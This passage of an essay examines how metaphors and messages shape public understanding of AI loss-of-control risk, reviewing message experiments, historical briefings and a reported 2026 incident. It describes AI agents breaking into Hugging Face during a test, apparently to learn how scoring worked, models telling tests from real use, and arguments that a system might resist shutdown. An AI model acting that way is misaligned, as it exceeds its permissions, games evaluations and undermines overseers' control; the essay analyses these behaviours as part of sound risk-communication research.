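A comparison can lead people to predict something false. Someone who thinks of AI as an app will expect the company that made it to be able to delete it, but the company can't delete a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Maas therefore seems too generous in suggesting that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

| Comparison | What it gets right | What it wrongly brings in | Which remedy it suggests |
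|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | It could do great harm, and governments want it for power over rivals | Someone must aim it, and inspectors can count every copy | Arms control, or building it first |
| App | A company makes it, profits from it and should answer for it | A programmer wrote the faulty part, so engineers can patch it or delete the whole thing | An update or a recall |
| Film robot | A machine might act against its makers' wishes | Consciousness, hatred and a metal body | Destroying the robot, or nothing, because it is only a film |
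| Medicine or aircraft | Good intentions don't prove safety, so the maker should have to show evidence | The product stays the same after approval, and the danger begins when customers get it | Tests and a licence before sale |
| Another species | One group can lose power to a more capable one that doesn't hate it | Evolved instincts, and people as bystanders who had no part in creating it | Not creating it, or keeping it contained |

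The image of AI as a film robot persists partly because ordinary language supports it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review research on why people see human qualities in machines. They say that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit, and that even experts slip into language that implies intentions. The sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", for example, treats the program as a speaker. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but has no human-like intentions. The term is accurate, but "ozone hole" caught on because people could picture it, and they have no such picture of an agentic tool.

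Comparing AI to an app, or to a tool in general, has one advantage over comparing it to a robot: it keeps responsibility with people. Making Science Public describes a 2025 paper on radiology which argues that calling AI an "assistant" or an "ally" lets responsibility shift away from doctors, while calling it a "tool" keeps them responsible. Similarly, a legislator who thinks of AI as a company's product knows which company to summon when the AI does harm.

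Medicine is the most useful comparison in the table for explaining why nobody can simply check that a system is safe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on what happened to patients. AI developers likewise have to rely on tests. The comparison is limited because a pill can't detect whether it is in a trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug.

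Comparing AI to medicine or aircraft also suggests that the danger starts when a product is sold. Maas notes that treating AI systems as products can leave out risks that arise during development. An accident in July 2026 showed why leaving them out matters.

### How reporters and lawmakers described the Hugging Face incident

During a security test that month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to the report, an AI system had "gone rogue", and an agent had "escaped containment" and triggered a "hack".

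The words "hacked", "escaped" and "rogue" each suggest a different kind of problem. A hack usually has a hacker, so readers may look for a criminal and ask for stronger locks. "Escaped" brings to mind a tiger or a virus, which suggests a better cage. A rogue was once loyal and has turned bad, which is close to the film plot. "Escaped" is probably the most helpful of the three, because an animal or a virus can get out without hating anyone.

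Later findings fitted none of the pictures very well. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked. A reader who had imagined one renegade machine would have been wrong about both the number and the motive. The break-in was much more like the example of Russell's robot and its coffee, because it was a means to an end that had nothing to do with harming Hugging Face.

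The phrase "kill switch" came from lawmakers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Although the name suggests a red button, the bill relies on a legal order, which works only if somebody notices the danger in time and the company can find and stop every copy of the model.

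The bill's text is more careful than its title. According to Reuters, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition doesn't require malice, and it covers a system doing something nobody asked for. It is also broader than what researchers usually mean, since an agent that wipes a customer's files by mistake might qualify even if anyone could have stopped it with one click.

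Lieu wrote on X that the problem was a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". "Guardrail" is a metaphor too. Making Science Public quotes a joke by the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe about a warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. He asked whether guardrails would help, or whether we should move to a different path. A guardrail also protects drivers who drift off the road by accident, but does much less to stop a driver who is looking for a gap.

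Lieu has a degree in computer science, and his bill defined the problem without describing a rogue AI, so his wording doesn't show that he lacked the concepts. He may have picked the phrase because it fits in a post and people remember it, but such a phrase can leave readers picturing a film robot even when the politician using it knows exactly what happened.

Other proposals treated AI more like a medicine or an aircraft. Six members of the House wanted independent auditors to examine the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner wanted companies to submit theirs to the National Security Agency before release. He also demanded secure testing that government agencies could watch throughout, and said the incident showed why they should be able to see it. This demand fits the incident better than checks before release, because the agents caused harm during a test and a rule covering only finished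 products would have applied too late.

One Reuters report can't show how the press as a whole covered the story, but some later headlines used similar language. Fortune wrote in August of a "rogue AI attack", while AFP gave the number of agents in its headline and said they had "coordinated" the attack.

### The gorilla dispute

Warnings about AI have used comparisons with other species for at least a decade. In a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that intelligence makes people powerful compared with other animals, and that machines more intelligent than people could be powerful compared with us. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. Russell later called this "the gorilla problem".

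An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus argues that the gorilla comparison assumes what it should prove. The comparison helps listeners picture helplessness, but it doesn't identify which abilities would give a machine that kind of power over people. Speakers go from a machine being better at one task to its being smarter in general, then to its being able to pursue a future of its own choosing, and finally to human extinction. The essay says this combines several separate claims in the word "smarter". It argues that speakers should explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who resist.

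This is a fair criticism of how many people use the comparison. Humans gained power over gorillas through living in large groups, talking and passing on what they learned, as well as through individual cleverness. A lone human without tools would do badly against a gorilla. So even in the original case, "more intelligent" is short for a longer explanation. Gorillas also never designed humans, tested them or had a way to switch them off.

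The best reply is that the gorilla comparison addresses a narrower question. Some listeners think a machine would have to hate people to harm them, or that people must stay in charge because they were here first and made the machine. Gorillas show that a species can lose power to another that doesn't hate it, even if it was there first. People have pushed gorillas close to extinction by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease, but rarely because they wanted to be rid of them. This example shows that such a thing can happen, but not that it will happen with AI or how likely it is.

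A speaker who uses the comparison this way still has to make the rest of the argument. He can name specific things an AI might do, such as copy itself, work faster than people, persuade them or break into computers, instead of talking about intelligence. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that AI can break into computers, but it is very poor evidence that agents could hold on to power over a country that was trying to stop them.

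Despite complaining about the gorilla comparison, the newsletter's author says the argument from instrumental convergence "deserves an answer", and correctly explains that a system might resist shutdown without fearing death. The author objects that the argument starts from a system with a goal, and doesn't show that any particular model has a stable goal or could defeat every attempt to restrain it. Someone who raises these objections already understands the concepts, so explaining the gorilla comparison again wouldn't answer them.

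### Calling it science fiction

Other critics compare AI to film robots. An essay in Persuasion, replying to the campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence, says that everyone knows the takeover scenario because it is "a persistent trope of science fiction". The science fiction label is effective because it is partly true. Many people did learn of the idea from films, and campaigners sometimes describe it as a film would.

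But people can't judge whether an idea is right by where they first heard it. Jules Verne wrote about a journey to the moon a century before anyone went, and H. G. Wells wrote about time travel, which nobody has achieved. In the case of AI, researchers also influenced film. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* resembles the researchers' warning partly because one of them, the mathematician I. J. Good, advised Stanley Kubrick on the film. Good had written in 1965 about machines that could design better machines.

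The label does contain one reasonable point. A story that people have watched many times can feel more probable than it is, and that could affect researchers as well as audiences. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's gut feeling about the chance of a takeover, but the argument still needs an answer, and the Persuasion essay goes on to give one. It denies that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale, that programs could improve themselves without limit, and that they would develop goals of their own. Readers can judge each of these claims without relying on films about robots.

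On goals, however, the critic argues against the film version, dismissing the idea that machines will decide humanity is a nuisance and exterminate it. The switch-off warning doesn't depend on machines making any such decision. The label may have misled the critic into responding to the Terminator instead of the coffee robot.

*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion article in Live Science, separates film robots from the risks of real AI systems. It calls a "Hollywood-style war" against humanity unlikely, but treats the Hugging Face incident as a serious example of AI systems hacking organisations. Its main concern is limited systems that pursue narrow objectives and have access to critical infrastructure, which "may accidentally harm us simply because they don't know any better". Apart from the word "know", this is close to what many researchers warn about.

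The article is less convincing when it says that cutting the power, cooling or network would stop most systems. Doing so would stop the machines, but somebody first has to realise that they need stopping. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

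## Experiments that test explanations and comparisons

Researchers can test whether an explanation or comparison helps with a message test, in which people are randomly assigned to read different texts and then answer the same questions. The questions can measure four outcomes. Comprehension means being able to reason with an idea, for instance by predicting what a system would do in a case the text didn't mention. Belief means thinking that a claim is true or likely, and concern means worrying about it. Willingness to act includes supporting a new rule, signing a petition or giving money.

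The four don't always change together. A person can understand why a robot might guard its off switch and still think it will never happen, or be terrified of robots without ever having thought about the switch. Climate researchers have repeatedly found this. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from a person living in the future. For some parents, the supposed writer was their own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026), a chatbot that gave personal advice taught people no more about which actions matter than a web search did, though the researchers thought it might do more to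 change behaviour.

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on about 59,000 people in 63 countries, and found that the most effective one depended on the outcome measured. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most, writing a letter to someone in the future raised policy support the most, and gloomy information increased sharing of a post the most. None made people work harder at a dull task that paid for trees, and some made them work less.

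### A short text on the greenhouse effect

The best evidence that an explanation can change both understanding and belief also comes from climate research. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark (2016) reported seven experiments in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*. They first asked people, including 270 in San Diego, how global warming works, and almost nobody could explain it. This was equally true of people who accepted global warming and people who didn't, so lacking the concept can't be what separated the two groups.

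The missing concept was the difference between visible and infrared light. Sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light, which greenhouse gases let through. The warmed ground gives off infrared light, which those gases absorb, so energy leaves the planet more slowly and the temperature rises. A reader who understands this can work out that a hole letting in extra sunlight isn't the main problem.

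Ranney and Clark gave the explanation, in a text of about 400 words, to students at universities in California and Texas. Some students answered questions before and after reading. Others answered only afterwards, to check that the first round of questions hadn't caused the change by itself. The students understood the mechanism far better after reading, and they also accepted global warming somewhat more. Across several experiments, with lessons lasting two to 45 minutes, the gains in understanding remained when the researchers retested people days or weeks later. Acceptance rose among conservatives as well as liberals, which counts against the idea that political loyalty makes explanation pointless.

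Two of the other experiments suggest that belief can rise or fall without any change in understanding. In one, people read seven striking statistics about climate change, with no account of the mechanism, and their acceptance rose too. In the other, people read misleading statistics, and their acceptance fell. The explanation clearly improved understanding and increased acceptance, but that doesn't prove the understanding caused the acceptance. Perhaps a text that sounds knowledgeable and scientific persuades even people who don't follow it.

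Much of the follow-up work has come from Ranney's own group, so more replications by other teams would help. Wider research suggests that effects will be modest. Jacob Rode and colleagues (2021) pooled 76 experiments that tried various ways to change Americans' attitudes to climate change, and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. Attitudes to climate policy were harder to shift than belief in climate change.

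An AI researcher could write a similar 400-word text about why a system might resist being switched off, but Ranney and Clark had the advantage that physicists agree on how greenhouse gases trap heat. The AI researcher could teach readers the argument, but to be fair would also have to mention that specialists dispute it.

### Crime as a beast and as a virus

A comparison is shorter than an explanation, and campaigners hope it will serve the same purpose. In the best-known test, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a paragraph about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read one with the same crime figures that described it as a virus infecting the city. When asked what Addison should do, nearly three-quarters of those who read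 about a beast proposed tougher policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. The others mostly wanted social reforms, such as better schools. Most people cited the statistics as a reason for their answer, and hardly any cited the metaphor.

If that result is sound, describing AI to a minister as a weapon rather than a medicine could affect which law she prefers, without her noticing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found that the metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the paragraph. This suggests that the metaphor works by guiding how people read what follows, so a speaker who wants a comparison to help should start with it.

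The result has not held up well. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran four experiments with improved versions of the same text. They added a version with no metaphor, because comparing only the beast and virus versions can't show which metaphor influenced people, or whether either did. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor, but people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

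Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, so the old list of policy options no longer divided people in the same way. With updated options, they again found that the metaphor affected people's choices. They may be right, but an effect that depends on an up-to-date list of answers is fragile. A single word probably nudges some readers on some questions, but it is unlikely to explain why a whole government treats AI as an arms race.

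These experiments measured which remedy people preferred, not what they understood about crime. They also dealt with a subject on which everyone already has views. A comparison might matter more for AI, because many listeners have little else to go on, or it might matter less, because they know too little about AI to draw any lesson from the comparison. Finding out would require a version of the experiment in which some people read about AI without a comparison.

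### Warnings that raise concern

People who read warnings about AI tend to become more worried. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present-day harms such as bias, or a source of benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were generally much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

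Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI is already doing. Their large experiments are good evidence that it doesn't distract individual readers. Freire and colleagues point out that it could still be a distraction elsewhere, for example by affecting which research gets funded or which problems regulators take up.

In these experiments, a headline raised concern even though it had no room to explain how training produces behaviour or why a machine with no feelings might resist being switched off. A rise in concern after a longer explanation is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything from it.

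Vivid stories about people raise concern as well. In an experiment reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI harm, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after the versions about a victim. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and the researchers concluded that vividness explained the difference. That is plausible, although readers may have called a story vivid because it had already upset them.

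The story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent was the most compelling, even though it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. But someone has to release a nerve agent, so the story illustrates the risk of misuse and not the risk of a system doing something nobody asked for. It is hard to write about a victim of loss of control, since it hasn't happened to anyone.

Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested texts about losing control of AI. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short readings, which took about three minutes on average. One listed experts' worries. Another explained instrumental convergence, using the example of an AI that tries to avoid being turned off so that it can design a power plant. The third, borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has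 to hire an adult to run it. The last was a story about companies and governments gradually handing over decisions to AI. Afterwards, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

These figures are probably too high. Wilson asked people how the reading had changed their minds, instead of asking their opinions before and after, so they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and the crime experiments showed that reading any text about a problem can shift opinion.

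Wilson also misread one of his own statistics. He took an effect size of 0.228 to mean that the readings had a moderate effect on concern. That number, Cohen's $f$, measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It comes straight from the test statistic $F$ for that difference, with 3 and 96 degrees of freedom:

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{3F}{96}} = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 1.67}{96}} \approx 0.228$$

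If the four texts had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have made $F$ about 1 and $f$ about 0.18. Wilson's $f$ for support for regulation was 0.176. So the pilot can't show that any text did better than another, as he acknowledges, and $f$ doesn't measure whether reading the texts changed anyone's mind.

The story about gradual loss of control scored highest for concern, with an average of 1.88, and the explanation of instrumental convergence scored lowest, with 1.24. A larger experiment might find the same order, but readers of the explanation could still have understood the risk better while worrying about it less. Wilson believes, from conversations with friends and family, that scepticism comes from not understanding the risks rather than from disagreement, but his survey had no question that tested this.

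### Messages that move people to act

Campaigners usually care more about what people will do than about how worried they are. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and did badly in every group, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes.

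Making people choose is a sensible way to rank messages, because otherwise many would call everything important. But it gives only relative scores. In a simple version, a message's score is

$$s = \frac{b - w}{n}$$

where $b$ is how often people picked it as strongest, $w$ is how often they picked it as weakest and $n$ is how often they saw it. A message that people saw 100 times, and picked as strongest 15 times and as weakest 40 times, scores −0.25. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to call one of them the weakest each time. A low score therefore can't tell us whether a message about extinction moves people a little, not at all, or away from acting. There was no group that saw no message.

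Because each theme had three messages, one bad message can also pull down the theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message, in which a speaker complained that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. A different message about extinction might likewise have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the message about existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Only the second is strictly a missing concept. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three explains the result. A simpler possibility is that people understand the message about extinction but care more about losing their job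 next year.

There is reason for caution because the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes, and they had already settled on jobs and relationships as promising themes before they wrote the messages. However, they take existential risk seriously, and they published a result that many people who share that worry would find unwelcome.

These results also show a gap between concern and action. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people have consistently said they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet messages about existential risk came last when people had to choose what would make them act. Both findings can be true, since people worry about many things they do nothing about.

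*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund from the British research organisation Social Change Lab, describes a "mobilization gap" between passive concern and active participation. It plans experiments on different AI harms, with outcomes such as signing a petition or joining a campaign, but doesn't mention testing whether people understand the harms. A forum summary of the trial, which involved 3,467 British adults, reports that environmental harm came first on an index of willingness to act and human extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

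The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports a different result. It says Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was "therefore the most likely to prompt social movements". The finding about concern may well be right, but the conclusion about social movements doesn't follow from it. People may fear autonomous weapons most and still find it easier to fight a data centre being built near their home, because they know which council meeting to attend.

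A few studies have recorded whether people sign real petitions, which is better evidence of support than a promise to sign. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They measured participants' factual knowledge about AI and automation, their beliefs about its economic effects, the policies they wanted and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Participants' knowledge was limited, yet pessimism about jobs was widespread and demand for government action was substantial. So people can want AI regulated without knowing much about it. Their demand may still be reasonable, since a person doesn't need to know how a machine works to fear that it will replace them. The risk of losing control of AI is harder to understand without that knowledge, because the danger lies in how the system works.

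### A talk at Harvard and a real break-in

A talk gives a speaker more time than a headline or a three-minute text. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

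Before anyone spoke, the audience put the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 50.5% on average. Afterwards the average was 56.9%, though 61% of people didn't change their answer. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

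| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if newcomers lacked concepts and Soares supplied them, but also if newcomers held their opinions less firmly, or if people who had heard the arguments before had already made up their minds. The missing-concept explanation fits poorly with the fact that newcomers gave roughly the same estimates as everybody else before the talk, so their unfamiliarity with the arguments hadn't made them less worried. However, the audience had chosen to attend an evening event with an alarming title, and newcomers who thought the idea ridiculous probably stayed at home.

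Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret the extra confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It could also come from the illusion of explanatory depth, since nobody asked this audience to explain anything.

The study had no control group, the speaker helped write it, and the results leave out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. A second audience that heard a talk of the same length on another risk would have shown how much of the change came from the arguments.

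Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 suggest that an actual event can persuade people when an expert's authority doesn't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which people turned a dial to show their reaction while they listened to a script. The late July script argued that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in. Many were horrified, and participants now found the risk plausible.

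The first round looks like a failure of trust, since conservatives had heard the warning and who gave it and weren't convinced. The account of the break-in may have worked because they didn't have to take a company head's word for the danger. Or it may have given them something they had been missing, such as the idea that a program can act outside a chat window. The dial readings can't show which explanation is right. Engagious also didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, which differed in other ways too. For example, the second dropped the claim that AI was making people dumber, which participants had rejected because they didn't think it was true of themselves.

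After hearing about the break-in, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which trucks come to life and kill people. The script had referred to science fiction and Hollywood, so Engagious can't tell how many would have thought of films unprompted. Moscovici's theory of anchoring predicts that some would. Someone who pictures *Maximum Overdrive* may be far more worried than before and still not know that the agents were apparently trying to work out how a test was scored.

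In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including a "kill switch" and government tests, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for a rule without first teaching anyone a concept. We can also infer little from support for a kill switch about what people think it would have to do.

### What each test measured

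The best-designed AI experiments, which used large samples and random assignment, mainly measured concern or attitudes to jobs and regulation. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* does aim to improve public understanding, but of how better design can reduce bias and serve the public rather than of how people might lose control of AI.

| Test | Outcomes measured | Main weakness as evidence about missing concepts |
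|---|---|---|
| Ranney and Clark, greenhouse effect | Comprehension, belief | Statistics without the mechanism also raised belief |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, crime | Preferred remedy | Steen and colleagues found no effect with better controls |
| Field, readings for AI specialists | Belief | About 22 people for each text |
| Hoes and Gilardi, headlines | Concern | Headlines explain almost nothing |
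| Stories about victims of AI | Concern | No story about loss of control |
| Wilson, three-minute texts | Concern, support for regulation | Self-reported change, no control group |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 18 messages | Willingness to act | Relative scores, no control group |
| Social Change Lab, AI harms | Concern, willingness to act | Its plan has no measure of comprehension |
| Boffa and colleagues, AI and jobs | Factual knowledge, belief, policy demand, petitions | Not about loss of control |
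| Kestin and Soares, Harvard talk | Belief, confidence, priority | No control group, worried audience |
| Engagious, focus groups | Belief, concern, support for rules | No random assignment |

### More worried and still mistaken

A message can raise concern without correcting a wrong mental model, because listeners can become more worried about the danger they already imagine. People who blame careless programmers or think of the Terminator will worry more about those things.

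Sometimes readers can get a misconception from the message itself. Wilson's text on instrumental convergence explains clearly why a system might avoid being turned off even if it has no desire to live. But it also says that humans assign goals to AI systems, which then interpret those goals too literally. A reader could reasonably conclude, as people do from stories about genies, that the goals just need more careful wording.

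Repeated testing can make this worse. Suppose a campaign tries ten versions of a leaflet, keeps the one that worries people most, then tests ten variations of it. If killer robots frighten readers more than an account of how AI is trained, each round will bring the leaflet closer to a film plot, even if nobody on the staff intends it. AI developers have a similar problem when they train a system on a score that only roughly matches what they want.

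Worry based on a mistake may not last. Someone who fears that a machine will become conscious will relax when a scientist assures them that today's systems aren't, even though the warning doesn't depend on consciousness. They may also support the wrong remedy. Campaigners might reply that they need pressure on governments now, and that experts can work out the details of a law. That is a fair argument when people are asked to sign a petition, but a weaker one when a legislator has to choose between two bills.

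### A test that would catch the mistake

A test of understanding should use cases in which alarm and comprehension lead to different answers. For example, researchers could ask people whether an AI system with no feelings could have a reason to stop engineers from switching it off. In the first case, the system is halfway through designing a bridge. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, it could have a reason, because it can't finish the design if it is off. In the second case, the system has finished the design and has nothing else to do, now or later. By the same argument, it has no reason to resist, because it would gain nothing by staying on. Someone who has merely become frightened of AI will tend to say yes in both cases, while someone who thinks that only a conscious machine could resist will say no in both.

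The researcher could then calculate

$$D = R_{\text{unfinished}} - R_{\text{finished}}$$

where each $R$ is the percentage of readers who say that the system could have a reason to resist. General alarm pushes up both percentages and leaves $D$ much as it was. Understanding pulls them apart. The invented results below show why this matters.

| What people read | Yes, unfinished bridge | Yes, finished bridge | $D$ | Very concerned about AI |
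|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article about something else | 40% | 35% | 5 | 30% |
| A frightening story | 70% | 65% | 5 | 55% |
| An explanation | 70% | 30% | 40 | 45% |

Readers of the frightening story are more worried than the others but can't tell the two cases apart any better than people who read about something else. A campaign that measured only concern would still choose that story.

Asking what the company should do if the system did resist would also show which readers still think of AI as ordinary software. Graders shouldn't know which text each participant read. The texts can't mention the bridge, or readers could answer from memory. The researcher would ask about the bridge before asking how concerned people are, so that thinking about their fears doesn't influence their reasoning. Two weeks later, the researcher would repeat the questions with new examples. At the end, participants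 could sign a real petition for a specific rule.

The test wouldn't need an enormous sample. Suppose 30% of people who read one text get both cases right, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with another text, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed for each text is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

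Testing three texts would take about 1,060 people, almost exactly as many as Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed, plus extra recruits to replace those who don't come back after two weeks.

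## Reports from people who briefed political leaders

Researchers cannot run an experiment that assigns hundreds of presidents and prime ministers to read different texts. Instead, historians infer how leaders understood a warning from letters, diaries and minutes, and campaigners report on meetings they led themselves. This is weaker evidence than a good experiment, but it concerns the people with the power to act. It also records objections that a questionnaire might not have covered.

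### Roosevelt hears about a German bomb

On 11 October 1939, the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted and Albert Einstein had signed. Einstein warned that scientists might soon be able to make a new kind of bomb from uranium. Jewish Currents' *Einstein's Letter to FDR* quotes his example of a single bomb that is carried into a port by boat and destroys the whole port and some of the land around it when it explodes. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt told Sachs, "what you are after is to see that the Nazis don't blow us up."

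Roosevelt's summary contains no physics. He didn't need to know what a chain reaction was, because he already knew about bombs and ports, and the Nazis had invaded Poland six weeks earlier. The familiar idea of an enemy weapon also suggested roughly the right response, which was to find out whether such a bomb was possible before Germany did.

The account of this exchange probably comes from Sachs himself, who had reason to remember it as a success. But the committee Roosevelt set up at first gave the physicists only $6,000, and the Manhattan Project didn't begin until 1942. So a leader can understand a warning quickly while his government does very little about it for two years.

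### Bohr's half-hour with Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had a harder message for Winston Churchill in May 1944: once Britain and the United States had built the bomb in secret, the Soviet Union, then their ally, would feel threatened and build its own. According to a recollection in The New York Review of Books, Bohr expected an "unheard-of arms race". He wanted the Western leaders to start working on international control of atomic energy before the war ended.

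*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes the 16 May meeting from British records. Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things. When Bohr asked if he could send a letter instead, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive one, "but not about politics". Physics World reports that Churchill asked Cherwell whether Bohr was talking about politics or physics, and said the new weapon was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs".

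If Churchill meant that, he had classed the atomic bomb with ordinary bombs. Roosevelt had done much the same in 1939, but that was enough to understand Einstein's warning, which was about an enemy's bomb. Bohr was warning about a danger that Britain and America would create by building the bomb themselves, and nothing in Churchill's experience of ever larger explosives would have suggested it.

Bohr was also hard to follow. Before the meeting, Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, complained about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" and wanted him to prepare a short summary. Six days after the meeting, Bohr (1944) sent Churchill a letter that began with courtesies and the history of the physics. He left the effect on international relations until the end, and a busy prime minister might well have stopped reading before then.

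But poor delivery can't be the main explanation, because Churchill had already read a clear version. On 21 March, Sir John Anderson, who ran the British atomic project, had told him in a memo that the world could have international control or, very soon, a nuclear arms race with the Soviets. Anderson also asked him to inform more ministers and the military chiefs, and Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" He rejected the proposal then and again in April.

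The two meetings differed in several ways besides the idea that each listener needed.

| | Sachs and Roosevelt, 1939 | Bohr and Churchill, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Germany might build a terrible bomb | The Allies' own bomb would start an arms race |
| Nearest familiar idea | An enemy weapon | A bigger bomb, or a leak of secrets |
| Request | Support research and keep in touch with physicists | Plan international control before using the bomb |
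| Cost of agreeing | A little money | A military secret and an exclusive partnership |
| Speaker | An economist the president knew | A foreign physicist who mumbled |

The cases differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that a missing concept decided the outcome. Roosevelt didn't accept Bohr's idea either. Bohr left their meeting on 26 August 1944 thinking Roosevelt was sympathetic, but about three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum rejecting the idea.

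### Did Churchill misunderstand or disagree?

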